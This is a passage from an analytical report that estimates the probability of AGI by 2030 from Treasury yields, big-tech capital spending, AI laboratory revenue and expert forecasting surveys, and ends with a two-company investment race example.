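If good news about AI lowers yields without making investors more pessimistic about growth, it must do so through a mechanism the simple model omits, and economists have proposed several.

One possible explanation for the fall in yields is the government's finances. The Two Cents newsletter post *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* sets out the view of Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron that owners of Treasuries are in effect betting on productivity. Faster growth would make the US government better able to pay its debts, so investors would accept a lower yield. But insurance against a US default should then become cheaper around good-news releases, and Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting change in its price. That insurance covers only five years, but five-year Treasury yields fell too.

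Ricardo Caballero's explanation is a savings glut. Wealthy households save a larger share of what they have, so when AI raises the value of their investments, the supply of savings grows and interest rates fall. Low rates then help support high share prices and further investment in AI.

Caleb Maresca starts from the same inequality but links it to bonds through a different mechanism. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of his paper, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's summary, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. Those who hold safe bonds may end up consuming less even as the economy booms, so they value the bonds more, which can lower interest rates despite faster growth.

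Caballero's and Maresca's explanations both depend on AI news making the owners of risky assets richer. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia shares did much better around AI releases than around random dates. This is a weak point in both explanations, even though the gains could have gone to the owners of private laboratories, whose wealth is not included in share indexes.

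Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), assumes that when AI takes over human work, each household will control a share of the AI labour that depends on its wealth at that moment. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand. They accept low productive returns on capital because owning it will bring them a larger share, while interest rates rise. If the shares are proportional to wealth, one-year rates reach 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Maresca has thus derived large effects in opposite directions from two reasonable accounts of who will own AI. An analyst must choose between such accounts before converting a yield into a probability.

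Daniel Björkegren's results suggest that how yields move around AI model releases may depend on ownership. Building on the earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, he found that yields fell around releases of closed-weight models, which the company controls, but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. One might expect this if closed models concentrate the gains among a few owners more than open models do. The argument about government finances explains it less well, since a freely available model should also help growth and tax revenue. But when Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek, whose leading models had open weights at the time, their overall results hardly changed.

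*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, an analysis by the large bond investor PIMCO, attributes about half of the fall to a lower term premium, the extra yield investors want for tying up money for many years. On that estimate, only the other half could reflect changed expectations about future short-term rates.

### What a 2.7% yield leaves room for

By May 2026 the yield on 30-year TIPS had risen 1.1 percentage points since the end of 2022, to about 2.7%, the figure Wachter and Wachter used. If AI had caused the whole rise, the formula would put the added chance of extinction or extreme wealth within 30 years at about 28%. But in a Mercatus Center interview at the end of March, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates.

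There are many other explanations. Governments have borrowed heavily, and some may borrow more to pay for defence and ageing populations. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, has warned that American deficits will push the neutral rate up. Stephen Miran, when he was a governor, argued that tariffs were pushing it down strongly. Michael Barr, another governor, expects AI to raise the neutral rate because companies will borrow to invest and households that expect higher wages will save less. He has raised his own estimate of the rate slightly. AI also raises rates in Wachter and Wachter's model, but only a little. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, thinks AI will hold down inflation and allow lower rates.

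To see what moved their neutral-rate estimates, Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes around each kind of news. The estimates have risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020. News about taxes, spending and deficits accounts for about 20% of the rise, a share they think is probably too high. Federal Reserve meetings account for none of it, and the estimates fell around AI releases. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. AI may still have contributed in ways that changes around release dates would miss, for example if investors learned about new data centres gradually from company accounts.

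Haver Analytics adds that the rise extends beyond the United States. The average neutral rate for eleven advanced economies climbed from about −0.3% after the financial crisis to roughly 1.2%. This counts only somewhat against explanations based on American deficits or American AI companies, because investors move money between countries and a large borrower can raise rates abroad.

The implied probability depends almost entirely on what the yield would be without AI, which nobody knows. In the next table, which uses the same formula as before, any yield above the assumed no-AI level counts as an effect of AI.

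| 30-year real yield without AI | Implied chance of extinction or extreme wealth within 30 years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56% |
| 1% | 40% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 2.5% | 6% |
| 2.7% or more | none |

Chow and colleagues' examples lie on either side of the table's last row. With impatience of 1% and growth of 1% per person, as in their paper, the yield without AI would be 2% and the implied chance 19%. With growth of 2%, as in their post, the yield without AI would be 3%, which leaves no excess yield to attribute to AI. If AI lowers rates, as it can in Maresca's later model, the table does not apply.

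It is also hard to infer timing from the 30-year yield. Investors who spread a 19% chance evenly over 30 years would put only about 3% on it happening by the end of 2030, but they would pay the same price for the bond as investors who expected the full 19% by then. But an 80% chance by 2030 would add 5.4 percentage points to the 30-year yield, twice the whole yield in May 2026, so under the standard theory bond investors cannot have been that confident of either extinction or extreme wealth.

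## The probabilities that experts state

Experts who answer surveys state their probabilities directly, so there is no need to infer them from bond yields or construction budgets. Their probabilities of AGI by the end of 2030 range from under 1% to about 70%, partly because they mean different things by AGI.

### A panel that votes on AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panelists first stated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then said when they would expect this agreement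 if it happens.

AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that is not mainly physical. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the same post describes the standard differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work.)

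This definition is harder to satisfy than "most economically valuable work at least as well as people", because a system that falls short in a single office occupation fails it, but easier in that it excludes physical work. The cost condition is also lenient. A system that costs five times as much as the worker it replaces would count as AGI but would have few customers, so the owner of a data centre would gain little from it.

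The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

### From a median year to a probability by 2030

It is easy to misread "median 2050" as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The 2050 date applies only to futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts gave those futures a combined probability of 80%. The overall probability is therefore

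0.80 × 0.50 = 40% by 2050

The same multiplication works for the other dates.

| By the end of | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the probability that AGI has arrived does not pass 50% until about 2057. The calculation combines the median answers to two separate questions, so it may not match the views of any actual member of the panel. Someone who thinks AGI is near presumably gives both a high probability that it arrives before 2100 and an early date for its arrival.

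The earliest published point is a 20% chance by the end of 2039, so a figure for 2030 requires an assumption about how the chance is spread over the years before then. If the yearly chance is constant from the survey until the end of 2039, it is about 1.6%, which gives 7% by the end of 2030. But the experts' answers imply a higher yearly chance, about 2.6%, between 2039 and 2050. If they think the chance rises over time, it should be below 1.6% in the first few years. A lognormal curve fitted to the experts' 2039 and 2050 dates starts low and gives about 2% by the end of 2030. A fair reading seems to be between 2% and 7%.

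### Every task and every occupation

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger sample of AI researchers four times since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, summarises the latest survey, which the group conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 respondents.

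The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one.

According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asks other respondents instead about "full automation of labor", the point when machines can do every occupation. The median forecast was 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in the latest round, still 56 years after the median forecast for machines doing every task.

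Taken literally, the questions should not produce a later date for occupations than for tasks. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. The question about occupations is about when they become automatable, and employers could take decades longer to automate them. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain the later date only if respondents also had deployment in mind. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers do not know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people asked about occupations picture specific jobs, such as surgeon or judge, but think of "every task" only in the abstract.

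For 2023 there is a second published point on each curve. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task at 2027, and a 10% chance of every occupation being automatable at 2037. These points make it possible to test the assumption of a constant yearly chance. If one knew only the 2023 medians, the assumption would give 11% for every task by 2027 and 10% for every occupation by 2037, which is very close to what the researchers said. Applied to the medians from December 2024, it gives these probabilities by the end of 2030:

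- every task: 1 − 0.5^(6 ÷ 18) = 21%
- every occupation: 1 − 0.5^(6 ÷ 74) = 5%

Each exponent is the number of years to the end of 2030 divided by the number of years to the median. The wording changes the probability by a factor of four, even though the two events should happen at the same time or in the opposite order. Both figures are also slightly too high, because AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that nothing seriously disrupts scientific progress.

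The 21% for every task is at least three times the 2% to 7% from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, even though the panel's definition is easier to meet because it excludes physical work and allows higher costs. Part of the difference may come from how the organisers combine the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that AI Impacts derives its dates by fitting a continuous curve to each person's few answers and then aggregating the curves. Both steps require judgement. AI Impacts averages the curves, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reports the median expert. If three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 1%, 5% and 60%, the median is 5% and the average is 22%, so a confident minority can account for most of the average without changing the median.

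Sarma and colleagues report that the way a question frames the forecast can shift the date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

### Questions about 2030 itself

Some surveys ask about 2030 directly, which avoids interpolation, but they don't ask about AGI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public to give a probability for each of three scenarios for AI in 2030.

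In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does years of research in months or days. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, but firms need not have adopted it.

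Economists on average gave a 61.4% chance to the moderate and rapid scenarios together. Only the rapid scenario resembles AGI. A system that meets the moderate description could still be unable to do most jobs, so the 61.4% is not a probability of AGI by 2030.

An earlier question to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel used similar scenarios and caused more confusion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), pointed out that the panelists had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI.

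Suppose one expert is certain that AI progress will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so obvious that everyone calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both would answer 23%, but only the second is giving a probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has since corrected the wording, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. Its 2026 question about AGI doesn't have this problem because it concerns a majority vote, which either happens or doesn't.

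Another objection in the forum post is that even the slow scenario is close to AGI, so someone who expects little progress has no suitable answer. That person can still choose "slow" as the nearest match, so this objection casts less doubt on the 23% than the confusion over percentages does. The objection might still matter if a list of ambitious scenarios makes rapid progress seem more normal to people than it otherwise would.

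The newest poll is also the most optimistic. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years.

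Together these groups make up 66% of the sample. This is a share of people and can't be read as a probability, because a researcher who thinks AGI within five years is barely more likely than not gives the same answer as one who is certain. With only 103 respondents, chance alone could move the share by about nine percentage points either way. A "wide range" of tasks is also a much easier standard to meet than every task or every occupation. Yet 52.4% of the same researchers said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must believe this and also think that AGI is at most five years away or already here.

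### Laboratory leaders and sceptics

Leaders of AI laboratories often give earlier dates than panels do, even for more demanding events. In an interview in early 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave about a 50% chance of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners, within one to two years and a 90% chance within ten. If he meant 50% by early 2028 and 90% by early 2036, his probability for the end of 2030 is about 65% by linear interpolation, or 72% assuming a constant yearly chance between those dates. Such systems would go well beyond AI that does most work as well as people, so his probability for AGI in the ordinary sense should be at least as high.

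Other executives make claims about AGI without giving probabilities. A *Bloomberg* article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that Astra might mark the beginning of the AGI era. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has declared that AGI has been achieved, though his earlier test was whether AI can create a billion-dollar company. Neither statement can be compared with a panel's forecast unless the speaker adopts the panel's definition of AGI.

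Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders are among the few sceptics to have published a number. In 2023 they put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, so their estimate for 2030 must be lower still. They mean AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which excludes expensive systems and ones with serious gaps. They multiply the probabilities of many necessary steps. This makes their assumptions visible, but the result can be far too low if the steps tend to succeed together and the estimates for later steps ignore this. For example, ten steps at 60% each give 0.6%, but raising each to 80% gives 11%.

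Servaas Storm is just as sceptical about reaching AGI by adding data and chips, but he gives no probability or date, so his view is as hard to compare with a survey as Huang's "yes".

Differing definitions alone cannot explain the gap between Amodei and the sceptics. Amodei gives odds of roughly two to one in favour of a very demanding event by 2030, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give odds of more than 99 to one against an arguably less demanding event by 2043. Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

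### How accurate the forecasters have been

Nobody can check forecasters' accuracy on AGI because, as Sarma and colleagues note, no forecasts of it have resolved. The available evidence of their accuracy comes from easier questions, on which AI has sometimes progressed faster than experts expected.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters debated long-term risks for four months (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). One question was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Events with a 2.3% probability do sometimes happen, so this result alone is weak evidence against the forecasters' judgment.

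The 2026 panel may also have underestimated AI progress. It forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four fifths of the expected increase had appeared within three weeks of the survey opening. The forecast will prove too low only if METR records a time above 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

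AI Impacts' dates have moved closer in every round since 2016. Good forecasts should not keep moving in a predictable direction, and each year without AGI should by itself make the expected date slightly later. However, there have been only three revisions, and the respondents change from round to round. The trend is also less consistent over a longer period. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts already gave even odds that machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person by 2040 to 2050.

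It is uncertain how far errors about benchmarks carry over to AGI, because benchmark tasks have checkable answers, while the panel's definition of AGI requires success in every office occupation, including those whose work is hard to test. If the error does carry over and AI moves twice as fast as the panel expects, the panel's 20% probability would apply to early 2033 instead of 2039. The two methods used earlier would then give probabilities of 11% and 14% by the end of 2030, far higher than before but still far below Amodei's odds.

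The choice of respondents could bias the surveys either way. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues it samples from. Because these researchers see unreleased models, their absence may make the dates too late. People who find the subject exciting or frightening may be more willing to answer, which could make the dates too early. Non-response matters a great deal when only a tenth reply. If those who answered gave 21% on average and the rest would have given 10%, the average for everyone invited would be 11%.

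AI Impacts has some evidence against a large bias of this kind. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That check covers observable differences, such as career stage, and cannot show whether people with early timelines were more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey and discusses effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead researcher argues that misunderstandings have made the method seem less robust than it is. The objection applies more to the survey's questions about extinction than to those about dates.

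The obvious reason to discount executives' predictions is their financial interest. A forecast of AGI within two years helps a laboratory raise money and recruit staff, and Amodei would gain personally if investors believed him. But he also called for slower development in September 2026, according to Insider.gr, which does not fit easily with the idea that he is merely promoting his company's product. Insiders may also be better informed, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether an early date reflects knowledge or self-interest.

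Forecasts from ordinary employees suggest that working at an AI company does not by itself lead people to make extreme predictions. Karger and colleagues found that differences between their five groups were small compared with disagreements within each group. The median AI company employee expected annual American GDP growth of about 2.5% in 2030, as did the median economist. Employees usually have a financial stake too, so their moderate forecasts are some evidence against the idea that such stakes fully explain extreme ones. These forecasts do not show that employees think AGI is unlikely, because economists forecast growth of only 3.5% even when imagining the rapid scenario.

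### Probabilities by the end of 2030

"Estimated" in the table marks an interpolation or extrapolation from published dates.

| Source | Event | Date asked | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | April–May 2026 | 2–7% (estimated) |
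| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | April–May 2026 | Not published; 40% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | December 2024 | 21% (estimated) |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Machines can do every occupation | December 2024 | 5% (estimated) |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | October 2023 | 18% (estimated); 10% by 2027 |
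| Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every occupation | October 2023 | Under 10%; 10% by 2037 |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | AI best matches the moderate or rapid scenario | Published March 2026 | 61% |
| Murphy and colleagues, experts | Expected share of the panel that will choose the rapid scenario | 2025 | 23%, not a probability |
| Cybernews, in Playtech | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | October 2026 | 47% of respondents say by October 2028, 66% by October 2031 |
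| Amodei | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Early 2026 | 65–72% (estimated) |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AI does nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less | 2023 | Under 1%, even by 2043 |

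## Spending, revenue and forecasts since 2024

Stated probabilities of AGI differ enormously. In October 2025, Cahn claimed that scientists were becoming less confident about AGI while companies were spending as if they were becoming more confident. Nobody publishes a direct measure of either trend, but dated forecasts can serve as a proxy for scientists' confidence and capital spending for companies' confidence. AI companies' revenue matters too, because the more ordinary customers pay, the less a given amount of spending depends on AGI.

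### Capital spending at five companies

The totals Wachter and Wachter compiled for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle date from June 2026. The next table updates them with the results the companies reported in the autumn.

| Year | Capex in the June paper ($ billion) | After the autumn results ($ billion) | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 226 | 51% |
| 2025 | 381 | 381 | 69% |
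| 2026 | 755 (forecast) | about 795 (forecast) | 109% |
| 2027 | 1,090 (estimate) | no company forecast | 37%, if the estimate is right |

The new figure for 2026 still includes the paper's $65 billion for Oracle. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the other four companies' own forecasts and gets $720–740 billion. In January, those companies had planned about $640 billion. Most of the increase came by July, and the October changes were small. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

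The 109% figure overstates the acceleration because Microsoft's entry for 2025 covers the fiscal year that ended that June, while its forecast for 2026 is for the calendar year. The table therefore counts eighteen months of Microsoft's growth as twelve. Fitzgerald finds that the four companies spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, which is probably closer to the true pace. *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, an article on a German investor site, gives about $203 billion for the same quarter and growth of more than 100%. The difference seems to come mainly from leased equipment, which Fitzgerald includes.

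None of the four has given a spending figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years*, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four together will probably reach $1 trillion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the hyperscalers. In August, Colette Kress of Nvidia predicted about $1.3 trillion for the five largest, though her prediction should carry less weight because Nvidia sells them chips. Even so, Wachter and Wachter's $1,090 billion no longer looks high.

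Their estimate for Oracle does look high. They expected $105 billion in 2027, but Oracle plans $70 billion of capex in the fiscal year to May 2027, plus $20–25 billion of advance payments for components, according to Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Soars 7% After-Hours*. Oracle's customers had also prepaid for $11.4 billion of the $28.5 billion it spent in its latest quarter, according to CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*.

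The bank UBS counts a wider group of companies and expects growth to slow. It forecasts AI spending of $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 (up 40%) and $1.5 trillion in 2028 (up 7%), according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*.

Long-term contracts may show more about managers' expectations than one year's capex does. Alphabet's purchase commitments rose from $332 billion in March 2026 to $924 billion in September. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) at $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

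Shareholders have not always approved of the spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its October results, the worst day in the company's history, even though Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled. Slow growth in search advertising was part of the reason, so the fall cannot be attributed to the spending alone.

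### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI laboratories usually quote annualised revenue, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The figures vary a great deal in quality.

| Date | OpenAI ($ billion a year) | Anthropic ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 (company statement) | – |
| Mid-2025 | over 12, ChatGPT only (Cahn, no source given) | over 5 (Cahn, no source given) |
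| End of 2025 | over 20 (company statement) | – |
| July 2026 | – | 60 (rumour cited by Cahn) |
| August 2026 | over 40 (press report) | – |
| End of September 2026 | nearly 70 (unnamed sources) | 71 (company filing) |
| End of October 2026 | – | 81 (company filing) |

OpenAI's finance chief gave the figures for 2024 and 2025. The $70 billion figure comes from Axios, which cited unnamed sources. A rise from $40 billion to $70 billion in under seven weeks is hard to believe, so probably either at least one of those reports is wrong or they measure different things.

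Anthropic's recent figures are much firmer because it published them in the filings American companies must make before selling shares to the public. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* takes the $81 billion from these filings, which also contain the revenue Anthropic actually booked. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives $386 million for 2024, $4.6 billion for 2025 and $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Revenue for the third quarter was $17.0 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

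Anthropic's revenue growth is slowing from a very high rate. Revenue in the second quarter was about 2.4 times that of the first, and revenue in the third was 47% above the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. October's rise from $71 billion to $81 billion does not show this yet, because the same monthly rate would compound to about 48% over a quarter, almost the same growth as in the third.

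These figures weaken Cahn's argument that only AGI could justify the spending. When he made it, the two laboratories' annualised revenue was about $17 billion, or 4–5% of the five companies' 2025 capex. By September 2026 it had reached about $141 billion, or 18% of expected 2026 capex. If OpenAI's annualised revenue was actually $40 billion, the share was 14%. In dollars, however, the gap between capex and the laboratories' revenue grew from about $364 billion to about $654 billion, which could be taken to strengthen his argument.

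Both comparisons are imperfect, because data centre owners receive only part of what the laboratories earn and also have many other customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 55% of its revenue. In the third quarter, revenue rose 39% at Amazon's cloud unit, 48% at Microsoft's and 103% at Google's, faster in each case than in the quarter before, although some of that money began as the cloud companies' own investments in AI laboratories.

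Higher spending need not mean a higher implied probability of AGI. In the first illustration of the break-even formula, a project that cost 1 and would be worth 0.7 without AGI and 4 with it had a break-even probability of 9%. Suppose that both the cost and the value with AGI double, while strong sales raise the value without AGI to 1.7:

(2 − 1.7) ÷ (8 − 1.7) = about 5%

Capex has doubled, and the implied probability has almost halved. If sales had only kept pace with spending, the value without AGI would be 1.4 and the probability would still be 9%. Cahn's first curve rises only if the value of ordinary AI business grows more slowly than the cost of data centres. The revenue figures since his essay give some reason to think that value has grown faster.

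### Whether forecasters moved their dates back

Cahn relied on remarks by three researchers and executives for the second curve. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, was dead. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote of a "gentle singularity", and Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, predicted a decade of agents rather than AGI in 2027. Only Karpathy's remark is clearly about timing. Sutskever was criticising a method, and the gentle singularity Altman described could still come soon.

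Published forecasts are a better test, though they are few. Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median date for "weakly general" AI moved later, to August 2028. That only partly supports Cahn, because if the median moved by less than the eleven months between readings, forecasters expected a shorter wait in July 2026 than in August 2025. On the harder question, which Andrews and Farboodi used in their study of bond yields, the median in July 2026 was October 2032.

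In April 2026, by contrast, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, moved their median forecasts to earlier dates. They are a handful of people who already expected AGI early, so their revision is evidence of how close observers reacted to new results, but weak evidence of what scientists in general expect.

Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates. Forecasts on Metaculus-style questions had gone from about 50 years away to about five. But these comparisons cover roughly five years, so most of the change could have happened before spending rose sharply. AI Impacts' latest survey doesn't test Cahn's claim either, because its respondents answered in December 2024, before most of the events he described.

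Cahn attributed the supposed loss of confidence to progress tapering off despite much larger clusters of chips, and he gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, as an example. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. The best score on it rose from about 142 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5, a pace of 11 or 12 points a year, and then to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, nearly 16 points a year. Cahn was therefore writing after a somewhat slow period, and the slowdown didn't last. METR's measure of software tasks is consistent with this, since it roughly doubled with a single new model in the spring of 2026.

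Neither measure shows how close AI is to doing most jobs, so a scientist could accept both and still think AGI is distant. But both measures together remove the main reason Cahn gave for expecting scientists to keep losing confidence. His claim about divergence was plausible for mid-2025, though the evidence was thin. Over the following year, the forecasts moved in both directions and the implied probability may have fallen, so there is no good evidence that the gap between them kept widening.

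### Revenue or forecasts

Since 2024, spending has followed revenue more closely than it has followed forecasts. Spending and revenue rose every year, and companies did not slow construction when some forecasters had doubts in 2025.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anything that rises steadily will seem to follow spending over so short a period. The five companies' capex in 2024, 2025 and 2026 has a correlation of 0.97 with the calendar year, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Comparing growth rates instead of levels removes the shared trend but leaves only two observations, one of which depends on a forecast.

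Timing does not establish the cause either. Large data centres take a year or more to plan and build, so managers must have approved much of the 2026 spending when the laboratories' revenue was a small fraction of what it is now. They relied on revenue forecasts, which may have included some chance of AGI. Revenue also depends on earlier spending, because new capacity raises sales when demand exceeds supply. Chittum quotes Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, as saying in October that this was still the case.

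Spending also affects the forecasts, because models based on computing power use hardware investment as an input. More investment brings their AGI dates forward. Cahn suspects that the spending may instead delay AGI over the next ten to twenty years. Laboratories hire away doctoral students and reward work that produces results within three years, and nearly everyone is scaling up language models, so a different idea, if AGI needs one, could take longer to find.

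The reasons companies give for their spending are some evidence of what they expect. Fitzgerald counts how often they mention superintelligence when they report their results, and in October the count was zero for both Amazon and Google. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, talked instead about cloud revenue reaching $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. But executives might well avoid the subject in front of nervous shareholders even if they thought about it constantly.

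Their customers are more open. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is eleven times its annualised revenue. According to Mint, analysts at Goldman Sachs don't expect it to generate positive free cash flow over a full year until 2030. Anthropic's commitments reflect a belief in something like AGI, but a hyperscaler that builds for Anthropic may believe only that it will pay its bills.

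UBS has listed what would make it expect a turning point in AI investment or revise its spending forecasts. The list includes slower revenue growth at the laboratories, weaker use of cloud capacity, falling prices that fail to attract enough new usage, more efficient algorithms, and tighter financing. Only one item, larger investments that stop producing matching improvements, concerns what AI can do, and none concerns the expected date of AGI.

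The evidence would be more informative if the laboratories' revenue stalled while forecasts of AGI kept moving earlier. If companies kept building anyway, belief in AGI would be a much better explanation than sales. The closest case so far is Anthropic's slower third quarter, when its revenue still grew by almost half in three months.

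## Why spending can overstate belief in AGI

A company sometimes builds data centres that it expects to lose money on, because it expects to lose even more if its rivals build and it doesn't. An analyst who assumes that the company expects a profit will overestimate the probability of AGI that its managers hold. The same error can arise if managers are spending other people's money, or if a supplier is paying part of the cost.

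### A race between two companies

Suppose two equally capable companies can each spend 100 to compete for a prize worth 180. (These numbers are illustrative.) If both spend, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 90 in return for its 100. If only one spends, it wins the prize, and the other loses existing business worth 40, perhaps because people abandon its search engine. The table gives one company's expected gain or loss.

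| | Rival spends | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Company spends | −10 | +80 |
| Company stays out | −40 | 0 |

Each company is better off spending, whatever its rival does. Both therefore spend, and together they lose 20. This result depends on the threat to their existing business. If staying out cost nothing, a company would stay out when it was sure its rival would spend, since 0 is better than −10.

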